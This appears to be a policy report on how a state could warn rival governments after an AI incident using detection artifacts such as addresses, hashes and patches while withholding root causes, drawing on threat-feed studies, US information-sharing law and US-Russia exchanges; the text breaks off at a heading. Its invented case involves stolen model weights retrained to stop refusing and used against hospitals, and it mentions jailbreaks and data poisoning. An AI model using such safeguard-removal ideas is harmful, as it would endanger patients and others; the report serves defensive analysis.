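# Warning rival states after AI incidents with detection artifacts instead of root-cause explanations

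## What is a defensive artifact, and what does it leave out?

When an AI system causes serious harm, or helps someone cause it, the government that learns of it first may want to warn other governments, including its rivals. A defensive artifact is something a defender can use to detect or block a threat or repair a system, such as a list of hostile network addresses or a software patch, shared without an explanation of why the incident happened. It leaves out the mechanism, or root cause, meaning the flaw, method or training practice behind the incident. Inside the United States, companies and government agencies already exchange artifacts, some automatically from machine to machine. Whether a state could usefully share them with a rival after an AI incident depends on how well artifacts work alone and how much of the mechanism the rival could work out from them.

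### One incident, sorted

An invented case shows what a defensive artifact includes and what it leaves out. Countries A and B are rivals. A criminal group breaks into an AI company in A and copies the weights of its best model, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The group retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and rents servers under false names. It then uses the model to break into hospital networks, lock patient records and demand money. The attacks hit hospitals in A first and reach B ten days later.

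By then A's investigators have artifacts that A (the sender) could give B (the receiver) within hours: the addresses the attacks came from, the scripts the model wrote on hospital machines, the accounts used to pay for the servers, and a repaired version of the hospital software. They also know, or suspect, the mechanism, meaning which fault in the AI company's storage let the thieves in, how little retraining it took to remove the model's refusals, and which part of its original training made it so good at intrusion. Six kinds of artifact come up repeatedly, and each omits something different.

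| Artifact | What it is | In the hospital case | What B still does not learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator of compromise | A trace of an attack that others can search for in their own systems | The address of the server that sent commands to the first hospital | How the group got into the hospital |
| Detection signature | A rule that flags data or activity matching a known attack | A rule that flags an odd comment line recurring in the model's scripts | Why the model writes that line |
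| Behavioral indicator | A pattern of actions, as opposed to a fixed string or address, that suggests a particular attacker or AI system | Login attempts on hundreds of machines at once, each adjusted within seconds to the last error message | What training produced the skill |
| Blocklist | A list of accounts, addresses, files or inputs to refuse | The accounts that rented the servers, for B's cloud companies to turn away | How A traced the accounts |
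| Weight hash | A short code computed from the file of weights | A code that B's cloud companies compare with files on their own servers | How the thieves copied the file, and what the model can do |
| Mitigation | A patch, changed setting, revoked credential or procedure that reduces the danger | The repaired hospital software, with advice to switch off remote access until it is running | The flaw that the repair closes |

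The weight hash appeals to a wary sender because B can look for the stolen file without A sending it. But an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if any part of the file changes, so a match is strong evidence of an exact copy, while the absence of a match proves very little.

Real investigators' notes mix defensive artifacts with details that could help an attacker. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives companies a checklist for reporting security incidents that involve AI. It asks them for addresses, domain names, hashes and timestamps, and for the remedy, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version. It also asks for the attacker's techniques and for the hostile prompt with the model's response, although others could reuse a working prompt in an attack. Even for sharing among friendly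 parties, CISA directs companies to use a separate reporting channel for proofs of concept (working demonstrations of an attack) that are not yet widely known, because they are sensitive. The playbook leaves risks to human life and health to other procedures, so in the invented case it would cover the break-ins but not the danger to patients.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Artifacts differ in how long they stay useful, because attackers change whatever defenders have learned to look for. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post by computer-security specialist David Bianco, ranks indicators by the trouble, or "pain", that an attacker suffers once defenders can recognize and block them.

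File hashes are at the base of Bianco's pyramid. He calls them the most accurate indicators available, since two different files almost never share one, but changing a single unused bit in a file produces an unrelated hash, and he doubts that many hashes are worth tracking. Network addresses come next, and a competent attacker can replace them at will. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because someone has to register them, pay for them (if only with stolen money) and wait up to a day or two for them to become visible across the internet.

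The middle of the pyramid holds distinctive traces in network traffic or on a machine. Bianco's example is a scanning program that identifies itself to websites with a name that is off by one space or semicolon. If defenders block every request with that name, the attacker has to work out how they recognized the program and then fix it, which may be trivial but takes some time. The attacker's tools are above these traces. Defenders who can recognize a program in many altered forms force the attacker to find or write another one and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top, meaning how an attacker works regardless of the program used. Defenders who can detect an attacker at that level force the attacker to learn new behavior or give up.

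In the hospital case, the weight hash belongs at the bottom because the group can retrain the model slightly or save the weights in another format, and B's search of its cloud servers will then find nothing. Bianco places similarity hashes, which stay close when the underlying file changes only slightly, higher, at the level of tools, because they survive moderate tampering. He was writing about malicious programs, and whether anything comparable works for model weights is a separate technical question. The behavioral indicator is near the top because the group would have to make the model carry out its intrusions differently to evade detection.

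The ranking is based on one practitioner's experience, not measurement, but other specialists have taken it up. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023 to help defenders write detections that are harder for attackers to evade. Bianco was prompted by a report that the security company Mandiant published in February 2013 on a hacking group it identified with a unit of the Chinese army. The report had seven appendices of technical detail. Bianco saw a lot of discussion among defenders of the long list of domain names, which the attackers could replace most easily, and hardly any of the appendix that described the traces left by more than forty of the group's tools.

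A rule near the top of the pyramid has to describe the attacker's method in order to catch it. Bianco's example is Pass-the-Hash, a technique in which an intruder reuses login credentials copied from a computer's memory. A defender who detects the technique itself, by inspecting Windows logs, has to know what it does. This is awkward for a state warning a rival, because the artifacts that last longest also reveal the most about how an attack works. They reveal only the attacker's method, though. B can learn something about how the intrusions work from a rule that catches the stolen model in a hospital network, but little about how the weights got out of the company or how the company trained the model.

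### A similar division in US law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to exchange threat data with the government and with one another. Companies that do so under the Act's terms are protected from liability and antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from public disclosure laws. These protections apply only to two categories of information.

The U.S. Code, under *Definitions* (2020), defines a "cyber threat indicator" as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list. The list covers hostile probing of a system, the commands an intruder uses to control it remotely, the actual or potential harm from an incident, security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them or of tricking a legitimate user into helping, and any other attribute of a threat that the law does not forbid disclosing. A "defensive measure" is "an action,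 device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that, applied to an information system, "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems or break into them without consent. The definition of an indicator has since moved, with the same wording, to another section of the Code, in the *Domestic Security* title.

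Mondaq's *DHS and DOJ Release Updated Guidance for Sharing Cyber Threat Indicators* summarizes simple examples from government guidance on the Act. A newspaper whose website is overwhelmed by hostile traffic shares an indicator when it reports the addresses sending the traffic. A signature that a company can load into its detection system to catch a phishing campaign is a defensive measure.

The Act therefore distinguishes a description of the threat from the means of stopping it, which is different from distinguishing artifacts from mechanisms. Any defensive measure in the legal sense is an artifact if it is shared without an explanation. A legal indicator may be an artifact, like the newspaper's addresses, or a mechanism, like a full description of a vulnerability and how to exploit it. In the hospital case, the flaw in the hospital software and the method used against it would both qualify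 as indicators. The training practice behind the model's skill doesn't fit the list of indicators well, although a lawyer could argue that the catch-all clause covers it. CISA says in the playbook that the Act covers information about AI only to the extent that it meets one of the two definitions, and Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

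Two other official definitions come closer to the distinction. NIST, the US standards institute, treats indicators, attackers' techniques, suggested defensive actions and the findings of incident analyses as separate kinds of threat information, so a sender could share the indicators and suggested actions but withhold the findings. The government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which implements the Act by sending data directly to participants' security equipment, defines an indicator more narrowly than Congress did. The Congressional Research Service quotes the program's definition as a "technical artifact or observable" suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or already past. Some of these indicators are unclassified but come from classified operations, in which case a company receives the hostile address without learning how the government found it.

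None of this gives Washington a channel to a rival government. The Act provides for sharing with federal agencies and "non-Federal entities", a term defined to exclude foreign powers. The same provision also covers sharing with the public, and a foreign government can read anything made public.

The Act's future was uncertain in late 2026. Congress wrote it to expire on September 30, 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. As of November 23, 2026, they were in force only under a stopgap due to run out on December 11. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's annual defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a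 legal definition of AI. However, the Senate's vote to open debate on its own version of the bill failed in July, 50 to 46. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

The amount of harm the lapses have done is disputed. Industry associations, which represent the companies that the liability shield protects, told House leaders that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities quickly. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat data, has not seen much change in sharing without a long-term law. That suggests established partners keep exchanging artifacts for a while without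 legal cover, but it is weak evidence of what rivals would do.

### What AI companies tell one another

AI companies have drawn up their own categories. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, as of its May 2026 brief, were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes what the agreement covers.

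"Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is planting corrupt material in a model's training data. Most of this is mechanism. A company can put the text of a jailbreak on a blocklist, but anyone else who has the text can use it as an attack. "Threats" concern attempts to access a model without authorization or to manipulate it. The Forum's examples are mixed, since cyber-threat indicators are artifacts, attack vectors are mechanism, and the names of likely attackers are neither. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing biological weapons or offensive hacking. This category contains no artifacts, because news that a rival's model has such an ability gives a defender nothing to load into a detector. The news is also intelligence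 about the rival's progress.

So even among six companies that want to cooperate, artifacts make up only part of one category of shared information. The companies can share the other information because they have accepted limits on its use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including developing indicators of compromise and improving safeguards, and restricts them to safety and security. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements across the member companies, but gives no figures. Rival governments could agree to the same limits, but neither could easily check whether the other's weapons laboratories were following them.

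### Why not simply explain, or say nothing?

Suppose A's officials tell B everything about the hospital attacks. B's intelligence services would then know a way into A's leading AI company, and perhaps into others that store their weights the same way. They would also know how to remove a model's refusals. B's own laboratories would learn which training practice makes a model good at intrusion. But B's hospitals could use almost none of this information immediately.

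Saying nothing is also risky for A. The group would go on collecting ransoms in B and could use them to fund further attacks in A. It could also launch attacks from hospital machines it captured in B, and A's police cannot reach a copy of the weights on a server in B. B's investigators might discover for themselves that the model came from a company in A, and mistake a criminal attack for an act of A's government.

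A may also be unable to explain an incident because it does not yet know the cause. CISA cites the difficulty of identifying root causes in AI systems as a reason for companies to share information "early and often". The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. An early warning would therefore often have to consist mainly of artifacts, even between allies.

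Artifacts may give the hospitals in B most of the protection of a full explanation at a fraction of the risk. But B has to accept a blocklist from an adversary without being told why each entry is on it, and a careful analyst can sometimes work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The largest gap concerns B's own AI companies. If they store weights the way A's company did, the addresses and hashes from this theft will not protect them from the next one, because they would need to know what the flaw was to fix it.

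## How useful are indicators without an explanation?

Security companies and government agencies have shared indicators for years, usually with little or no explanation of the attacks behind them. They want the sharing to succeed, so their results are a fair guide to what country B could expect if country A sent it a list of hostile addresses without explanation. B would have one advantage, because A's warning would concern a single incident that A had investigated, whereas most shared lists contain whatever the sender's sensors happened to detect.

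### Shared lists miss most of the threat

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examines 55 threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that a publisher keeps updating and customers can load into their security equipment. Forty-seven listed network addresses and eight listed file hashes. Some were public, some came through a paid aggregator, and some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies pool data. The team collected the feeds hourly and based most of its analysis on data from December 2017 to July 2018.

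Coverage is the share of a threat that a feed lists, so measuring it requires knowing about attacks the feed missed. To find these, the team used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million internet addresses that are almost all unused. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so the traffic comes largely from machines sweeping the internet for weaknesses. The team counted a machine as a scanner if it tried the same service on 25 of the addresses within five minutes. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners, and the nine feeds devoted to scanning together listed 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

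As far as the team could check, most of the addresses the feeds listed were correct, since the telescope had also detected 85% of them. B therefore has good reason to investigate if it finds one of A's addresses in its hospital records, but it learns very little if it finds none.

A telescope can measure scanning but not most other threats, so for those the team compared the feeds with one another. If feeds meant to list the same kind of attacker have different entries, each must be missing entries that the others have. In the scanning category, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed, as did 88% in feeds of machines that guess passwords. For botnets, malware servers, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws, over 97% did. The results were similar for feeds the team had collected in 2016.

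Paid indicators have the same problem. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial providers in a market where the top firms charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups, but on average only 2.8% of the network addresses for a group appeared in both providers' data, along with 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file hashes. Less than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in four large free feeds.

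The overlap between two providers' lists of indicators gives a rough estimate of how complete each list is. In a comparison covering five months of 2018, the second provider listed 13% of the first provider's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If each provider had found indicators at random, the second would have found about 13% of all the indicators there were to find, and the first about 1.3%. These estimates are too low if the providers watch different customers and so see different attacks, and too high if one copies from the other. Even with a generous correction for different customers, neither list was close to complete.

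Newer studies find the same lack of overlap. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a tool that gathers indicators from social media. Over 31 days, the tool collected 4,914 domains and web addresses, 95.4% of which were absent from PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites. Some of those may be harmless or already on other lists. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in at least one of six public feeds, the tool reported 18.7% before any of the feeds did.

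*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) examined public sources and attacks on critical infrastructure. When it counted only the 129 of 161 warning signals most strictly tied to an attack, the top group of security vendors covered two thirds of the attacks on its own, while coverage by government advisories fell sharply. The study included only attacks that had left at least one public warning sign, so the two-thirds figure overstates the vendors' coverage and does not measure how many attacks without such signs the same sources would miss.

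The evidence is more encouraging for new dangers. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* examined a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when they were added, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A warning about stolen model weights would probably resemble the COVID-19 part of that list, because B's defenders would not yet be looking for what A described.

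### How quickly indicators arrive and expire

Feeds are also slow. Li and colleagues found that most scanning feeds listed an address a median of one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest took a median of almost nine. Delays for file hashes varied far more. Three feeds were about as fast as VirusTotal, a public service that runs files through more than 70 antivirus scanners, but in another, a quarter of the hashes arrived at least 1,680 days after the file was first uploaded to VirusTotal. Bouwman and colleagues compared two paid providers and found that when both listed an indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first on average, although the small overlap left only 44 cases to measure.

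A government that investigates an incident itself can get indicators in less than a month. In the hospital case, A's investigators have the attackers' addresses within hours, and the attacks reach B ten days later. The attackers may have stopped using those addresses by then.

*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on planning searches for intruders, adds rough times to the ranking in Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. An attacker would need under an hour to rebuild a program so that its hash no longer matches, a day or two to rent a new server, and possibly months to change the way an attack works. These times were not measured, but if they are roughly right, the criminal group could have changed servers at least five times before its first attack in B.

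Feed publishers disagree on how long an indicator stays valid. Li and colleagues found one feed that kept each address for 90 days and another that kept each for 30. In several feeds most entries lasted less than 10 days, while a list of malware servers kept over 99% of its entries for the whole study. In each of three malware feeds, more than 40% of the 2018 entries had also been listed two years earlier, while all but one of the botnet feeds had no such overlap. A customer who receives only the list can't tell whether the long-lived entries are servers that criminals kept running or entries that nobody removed.

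Network addresses and hashes also expire in different ways. A hash of a malicious file remains correct, because the file never becomes harmless, but it stops being useful once the attacker changes the file. An address can pass to an innocent customer of the same hosting company, and anyone who still blocks it then cuts off a legitimate user. A sender who gives no explanation should therefore at least attach the date it last saw each address in use and a date after which the receiver should stop blocking it.

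Defenders make indicators expire sooner, because an attacker who learns that someone has spotted a server has a reason to abandon it. Commercial providers usually vet their customers partly to keep attackers from finding out. Bouwman and colleagues quote a director at the security company CrowdStrike who claimed that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of its infrastructure. If so, detection sets the attacker back considerably, but it also makes the list of old servers obsolete for everyone who has not yet searched their records.

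A faces the same trade-off with B. Sending the addresses privately to B's government would keep them useful for longer than announcing them, but the government can't protect hospitals without passing the list on, and each recipient makes a leak more likely. The group will notice its connections failing once B starts blocking, so B should search its past records before it blocks anything. The search can reveal which hospitals the group has already entered, even if the group later rents new servers.

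### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program (AIS) is the largest official attempt to exchange indicators without explanations. CISA runs it free of charge, and participants include some foreign partner governments. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

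| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

The collapse in 2022 happened largely because one federal agency, which had been contributing about 9 million entries, stopped. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes the inspector general's explanation that the agency had "unspecified security concerns". Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. According to the inspector general, CISA had done too little to recruit other participants. Running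 the service costs about $1 million a month.

The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of protection. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS OIG 2022) reports that inspectors could not validate CISA's claim that the number had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020. Federal and private participants told the inspectors that most indicators came with too little context to decide what to do about them. The inspectors blamed the system's limited functions, a shortage of staff and outside factors. They had found the same problems in 2017 and 2018, when CISA made limited progress on quality even as the number of indicators grew (DHS OIG 2020).

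Other evidence is more favorable. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 review called AIS useful and effective, although only 10 of the 135 organizations the inspectors approached gave feedback, none of them a federal agency. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a joint report by the inspectors general of seven parts of the government, which found sharing under the 2015 Act adequate but listed obstacles to it. That judgment concerns whether agencies share as Congress asked them to. None of these reviews measured how many attacks the indicators stopped.

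The dependence on single contributors matters for a channel between rivals, which might have only two contributors. Even friendly agencies under one government couldn't stop one of them from leaving over a security concern, and most of the federal data left with it.

### Acting on an entry that nobody has explained

A receiver who blocks every address on a list will sometimes block legitimate services. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to popular websites in 21 of the 47 address feeds. One list of malware servers included GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and another included the file-storage service Dropbox. The second list also included 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve pages for many unrelated websites from the same machines. An attacker may well have used each of those services, which would make the entries accurate in a narrow sense, but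 a hospital that blocked them would lose access to everything else at the same addresses.

The hash feeds were cleaner, with less than 1% of entries matching known legitimate software. These included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. The researchers suggest that such entries can appear by mistake, when malware inserts itself into a running legitimate program and a user then reports the program as malicious. A sender who wanted to disrupt a rival could produce the same kind of entry deliberately, and the recipient could not tell from the entry alone whether it was a mistake.

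Whether B should block an address depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on how likely A is to be right. Let *p* be the probability that an entry is hostile, *H* the harm of leaving a hostile address open, and *D* the damage from blocking an innocent one. Blocking does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). If no hospital in B has any business with an address, *D* might be a hundredth of *H*, and B should block the address even if it thinks there is only a 2% chance that A is right. If the address carries laboratory results between hospitals, *D* might be nine times *H*, and B should block it only if it is more than 90% sure.

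An explanation helps mainly because B can use it to work out *p*. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who buy commercial threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. All 14 valued context, meaning information that lets them understand an alert and explain it to others. A manager at a company that protects other firms' networks described phoning customers at 2 a.m. about critical alerts that turned out to be false, and then having to explain what had triggered them. The head of security operations at an internet provider said he accepts that suppliers cannot always name their sources, but he needs some idea of how an indicator got on the list before he can use it.

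The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the last remark points to an important distinction for A. The internet provider wanted to know why an entry was on the list, which A could explain without giving the root cause of the incident. A could tell B that a certain address sent commands to a captured hospital machine on three dates in March, that A's investigators saw this in the machine's records, and that they are highly confident. That would settle most of B's doubts about the entry.

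This kind of context can still be sensitive if it reveals how A watches the attackers, as with the AIS indicators that come from classified operations. A would have to decide for each entry whether it could reveal where the address came from. For entries it could not explain, A could still state its confidence and advise B to watch for the address without blocking it.

Paying customers can also ask questions. According to Bouwman and colleagues, contracts typically allow around ten formal requests for information a year, and one interviewee's organization had a provider's analyst assigned to it half-time. If B could ask A even a few questions, such as whether an address was still active when A last checked, A could leave much more out of the original message.

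### What a receiver can test for itself

B can check many artifacts against records it already holds, without trusting A or telling A what it finds. What the checks can establish depends on the artifact.

Addresses and domains are the easiest indicators to check. Li and colleagues used mostly public data to look for three kinds of bad entry: addresses that nobody on the internet could have reached in the week before they were listed, addresses of popular websites, and addresses belonging to content delivery networks. B could then search its own traffic records. If thousands of machines in B have contacted an address every day for years, it is probably a shared service, even if attackers also use it. B can use the records to estimate roughly how much damage blocking would do (*D* in the formula above), even when it cannot tell from them whether the entry is right.

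Detection signatures and behavioral indicators are also testable, because B can run them over stored files and activity records, counting alerts without blocking anything. Suppose B runs A's signature over 30,000 files chosen at random from before the group became active and finds no matches. B can then be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of files. A hospital network that handles a million files a day could still see as many as 100 false alarms daily, so B would want a larger test before letting the signature delete anything. The test can't show how many real attacks the signature would miss unless B already has examples of them.

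B can check an ordinary file hash against lists of known legitimate software and antivirus services, but these checks work worst when the warning is most valuable. When the researchers looked up a sample of 80,000 hashes from Facebook's feed in VirusTotal, about half matched files that the service had on record but that none of its scanners flagged as malicious. They suspected that Facebook had found threats aimed at its own users, such as malicious browser extensions, which few others had reason to look for. B would have the same problem with a hash of stolen model weights, since no public service would recognize it. If B's cloud companies found a matching file, however, B could examine it directly instead of relying on A's description.

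B can check a blocklist of accounts only if those accounts have been active in B. Its cloud companies can see what a customer has run on their servers, but they have nothing to inspect if an account was active only in A. They can still monitor that account, which is less disruptive than closing it and easier to reverse.

Patches are the hardest to check. B can and should test one on a spare machine to confirm that the hospital software still works, since a faulty patch can stop the equipment it was meant to protect. Showing that an adversary's patch contains nothing hidden is far more difficult. If a commercial company makes the software, A can avoid this problem by telling B which version to install and letting B get it from the company.

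Tests of this kind can't show what A has left out. One professional interviewed by Bouwman et al. warned colleagues to expect national bias, arguing that an American provider would never report American spying. If A's intelligence services had used some of the same rented servers as the criminals, A might drop those addresses from its list, and B would see only a shorter list of correct entries.

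B can, however, judge A's record over time. One bank in the same interviews was attacked by an advanced group and separately asked four providers what they knew about it. One had nothing to offer, one gave an account that the bank's own observations contradicted, and two were right. After several more trials of this kind, the bank chose to work with those two. B could compare A's artifacts with attacks that its own investigators already understood, and give later warnings more weight if the early ones proved accurate. This method works well against carelessness, but less well against a sender willing to be accurate for years so that B will believe one false warning.

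## Have rival states exchanged indicators before?

B can check A's warnings against its own findings over time only if the two governments exchange artifacts more than once. The United States planned regular exchanges with Russia in 2013 and with China in 2016. It is hard to establish how much either rival received, because most of the evidence is joint announcements and later remarks by officials defending their own governments.

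### The 2013 agreement with Russia

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that their national computer emergency teams, which help domestic organizations deal with attacks, would exchange artifacts on a continuing basis. The American team, US-CERT, was part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the teams would share "technical information about malware or other malicious indicators" so that the receiver could act before a threat did damage.

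The presidents also arranged two ways to talk about incidents. Officials could send formal questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the US State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defense that have exchanged arms control messages since the late 1980s. In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure voice line.

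In the emergency teams' exchange, the United States would tell Russia about threats that appeared to come from Russian territory, and Russia would do the reverse. In the hospital case, A would tell B about a server that the criminals had rented in B, which A would want B to shut down, but not about a server in a third country that was about to attack hospitals in B. Such an indicator is close to a complaint, because the sender wants the receiver to stop something and the receiver may gain little by doing so.

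The presidents' joint statement (Obama administration, 2013) described the channel between the teams as already in place. That November, a working group met in Washington under Michael Daniel, the White House coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, his Russian counterpart. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* gives the nuclear centers as its example of the new measures and does not mention indicators.

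No public record appears to describe any indicator that one emergency team sent the other under the agreement, or any network that either country protected with one. Russia's special presidential representative for information security claimed in The Jakarta Post's *How absurd Russia's cyberattack on US* (2019) that the two governments had used the 2013 channel "more than once" and had kept up routine technical contact while Obama was president. His only example was the 2016 election. But Luke Dembosky, who spent nearly three years in Moscow as the US Justice Department's cyber attaché, described "little-to-no cooperation on the day-to-day stuff" in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*. He worked on criminal cases, so he may not have seen everything the emergency teams did.

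### What Washington sent Moscow about the 2016 election

On October 31, 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the White House sent Moscow a message about hostile activity aimed at state election systems. CyberScoop reported that the message went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to NBC Philadelphia, that link now uses emails and attachments instead of a telephone, so it can carry a list of IP addresses as easily as a diplomatic note.

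The October 31 message was more of a protest than a warning about a new danger. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated Russian interference in the election, found that US officials believed Obama had delivered the warning when he spoke to Putin in September. On October 7, Obama also sent Putin a written threat of economic consequences, and US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that using the cyber line was a response to Russia's frequent objection that Washington was not using the standard official channels. According to NBC, the White House also used the message to tell Moscow that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to those standards.

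Officials disagree about what happened next. Daniel told The Daily Beast that a reply came after a couple of days, that it essentially asked for more information, and that the communication ended there. The Senate committee counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three were substantive. It also found that the United States sent more technical information after its first message.

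Russian officials have described this additional material. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of the Security Council, called the October message "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated media reports. He said a more detailed request in early 2017 listed network addresses and evidence of an attack. Nikolai Murashov, a senior official at Russia's national center for computer incidents, told reporters that Russian experts had examined the American technical information before Donald Trump's inauguration. If both men are right, the addresses arrived in the first three weeks of January 2017, and Daniel may have been describing only the autumn exchange.

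So artifacts did pass from one rival to the other at least once. The two sides disagree about what Russia did with them. Khramov said that Moscow gave "exhaustive answers, including a technical plan", and that Washington never followed up. According to the Senate committee, Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had been a victim of some of it too. An unnamed senior US official called the response to the October message "noncommittal". The two sides also disagree about the subject of the correspondence. In Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, Murashov says the October request concerned the break-in at the Democratic National Committee, while the White House had said it concerned state election systems.

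Publishing the messages would settle some of this. Murashov offered in December 2018 to do so if Washington consented. Russia's special representative wrote that Washington had refused because the data were sensitive, which he considered a pretext, but the reason could equally be true. If Russian intelligence had been running the operation, as Washington believed, it would have learned from the addresses which servers to abandon and, from those missing, which ones the Americans might not have noticed.

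Sending artifacts to a suspect is generally difficult because the specific addresses an innocent government needs to investigate can also help a guilty one hide. The White House may have kept the October message vague for that reason, although this gave Moscow an easy excuse for doing nothing. Murashov's center also belonged to the FSB, Russia's security service, according to RT's *Moscow ready to release correspondence with US on alleged Russian election meddling*, so the technical information went to an intelligence agency of the accused government. In the hospital case, A suspects a criminal group and not B's government, so sending the addresses is less risky.

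James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee that the Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed". If it did, the indicators were probably not the reason. Obama's warnings and the public accusation had come earlier, and the specific addresses probably arrived after the election. Clapper was also describing restraint by the attackers, not better protection for anyone who had received a list.

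### An open line with little on it

At their first meeting, in Hamburg in July 2017, Trump and Putin announced a plan for regular consultations on cyber security, but Washington dropped it two days later (Chernenko, *Cyber space*, 2022). In September 2020 Putin asked to revive what the two countries had agreed in 2013, proposing to restore a regular high-level dialogue and keep the channels between the nuclear centers and the emergency teams working (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*, 2020). The matter was still unsettled in December 2025, when Khramov said cooperation was possible if Washington took an appropriate attitude, according to Sputnik's *Resumption of Russia-US Cybersecurity Cooperation Depends on Washington* (2025). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Khramov's remark is useful mainly as evidence that the cooperation had stopped.

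The equipment stayed in operation after the cooperation ended. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes an American center that technical staff still operated 24 hours a day, immediately translating incoming messages and passing them to the relevant agencies. It exchanged messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, some of which covered cyber matters. A former National Security Council staff member told The Daily Beast that White House staff also tested the voice line with Russia every day during the Obama administration. Christopher Painter, then the State Department's senior cyber diplomat, said that someone always answers it, however bad relations are.

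A maintained hotline lets a state send a warning quickly, but the receiving state still needs people who know what to do with a file of indicators. Dembosky thought that a hotline between countries with no trust in each other will fail. The US and Russian governments also disagreed about what cybersecurity meant. For US officials, it meant keeping computer systems and infrastructure safe from intrusion. One former State Department official said the Russians had a much broader definition, which included monitoring private citizens' communications. Under that definition, a list of "malicious" addresses could include websites whose content Moscow disliked, and a receiver with only the addresses would have to find that out for itself.

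### The commitments between Washington and Beijing

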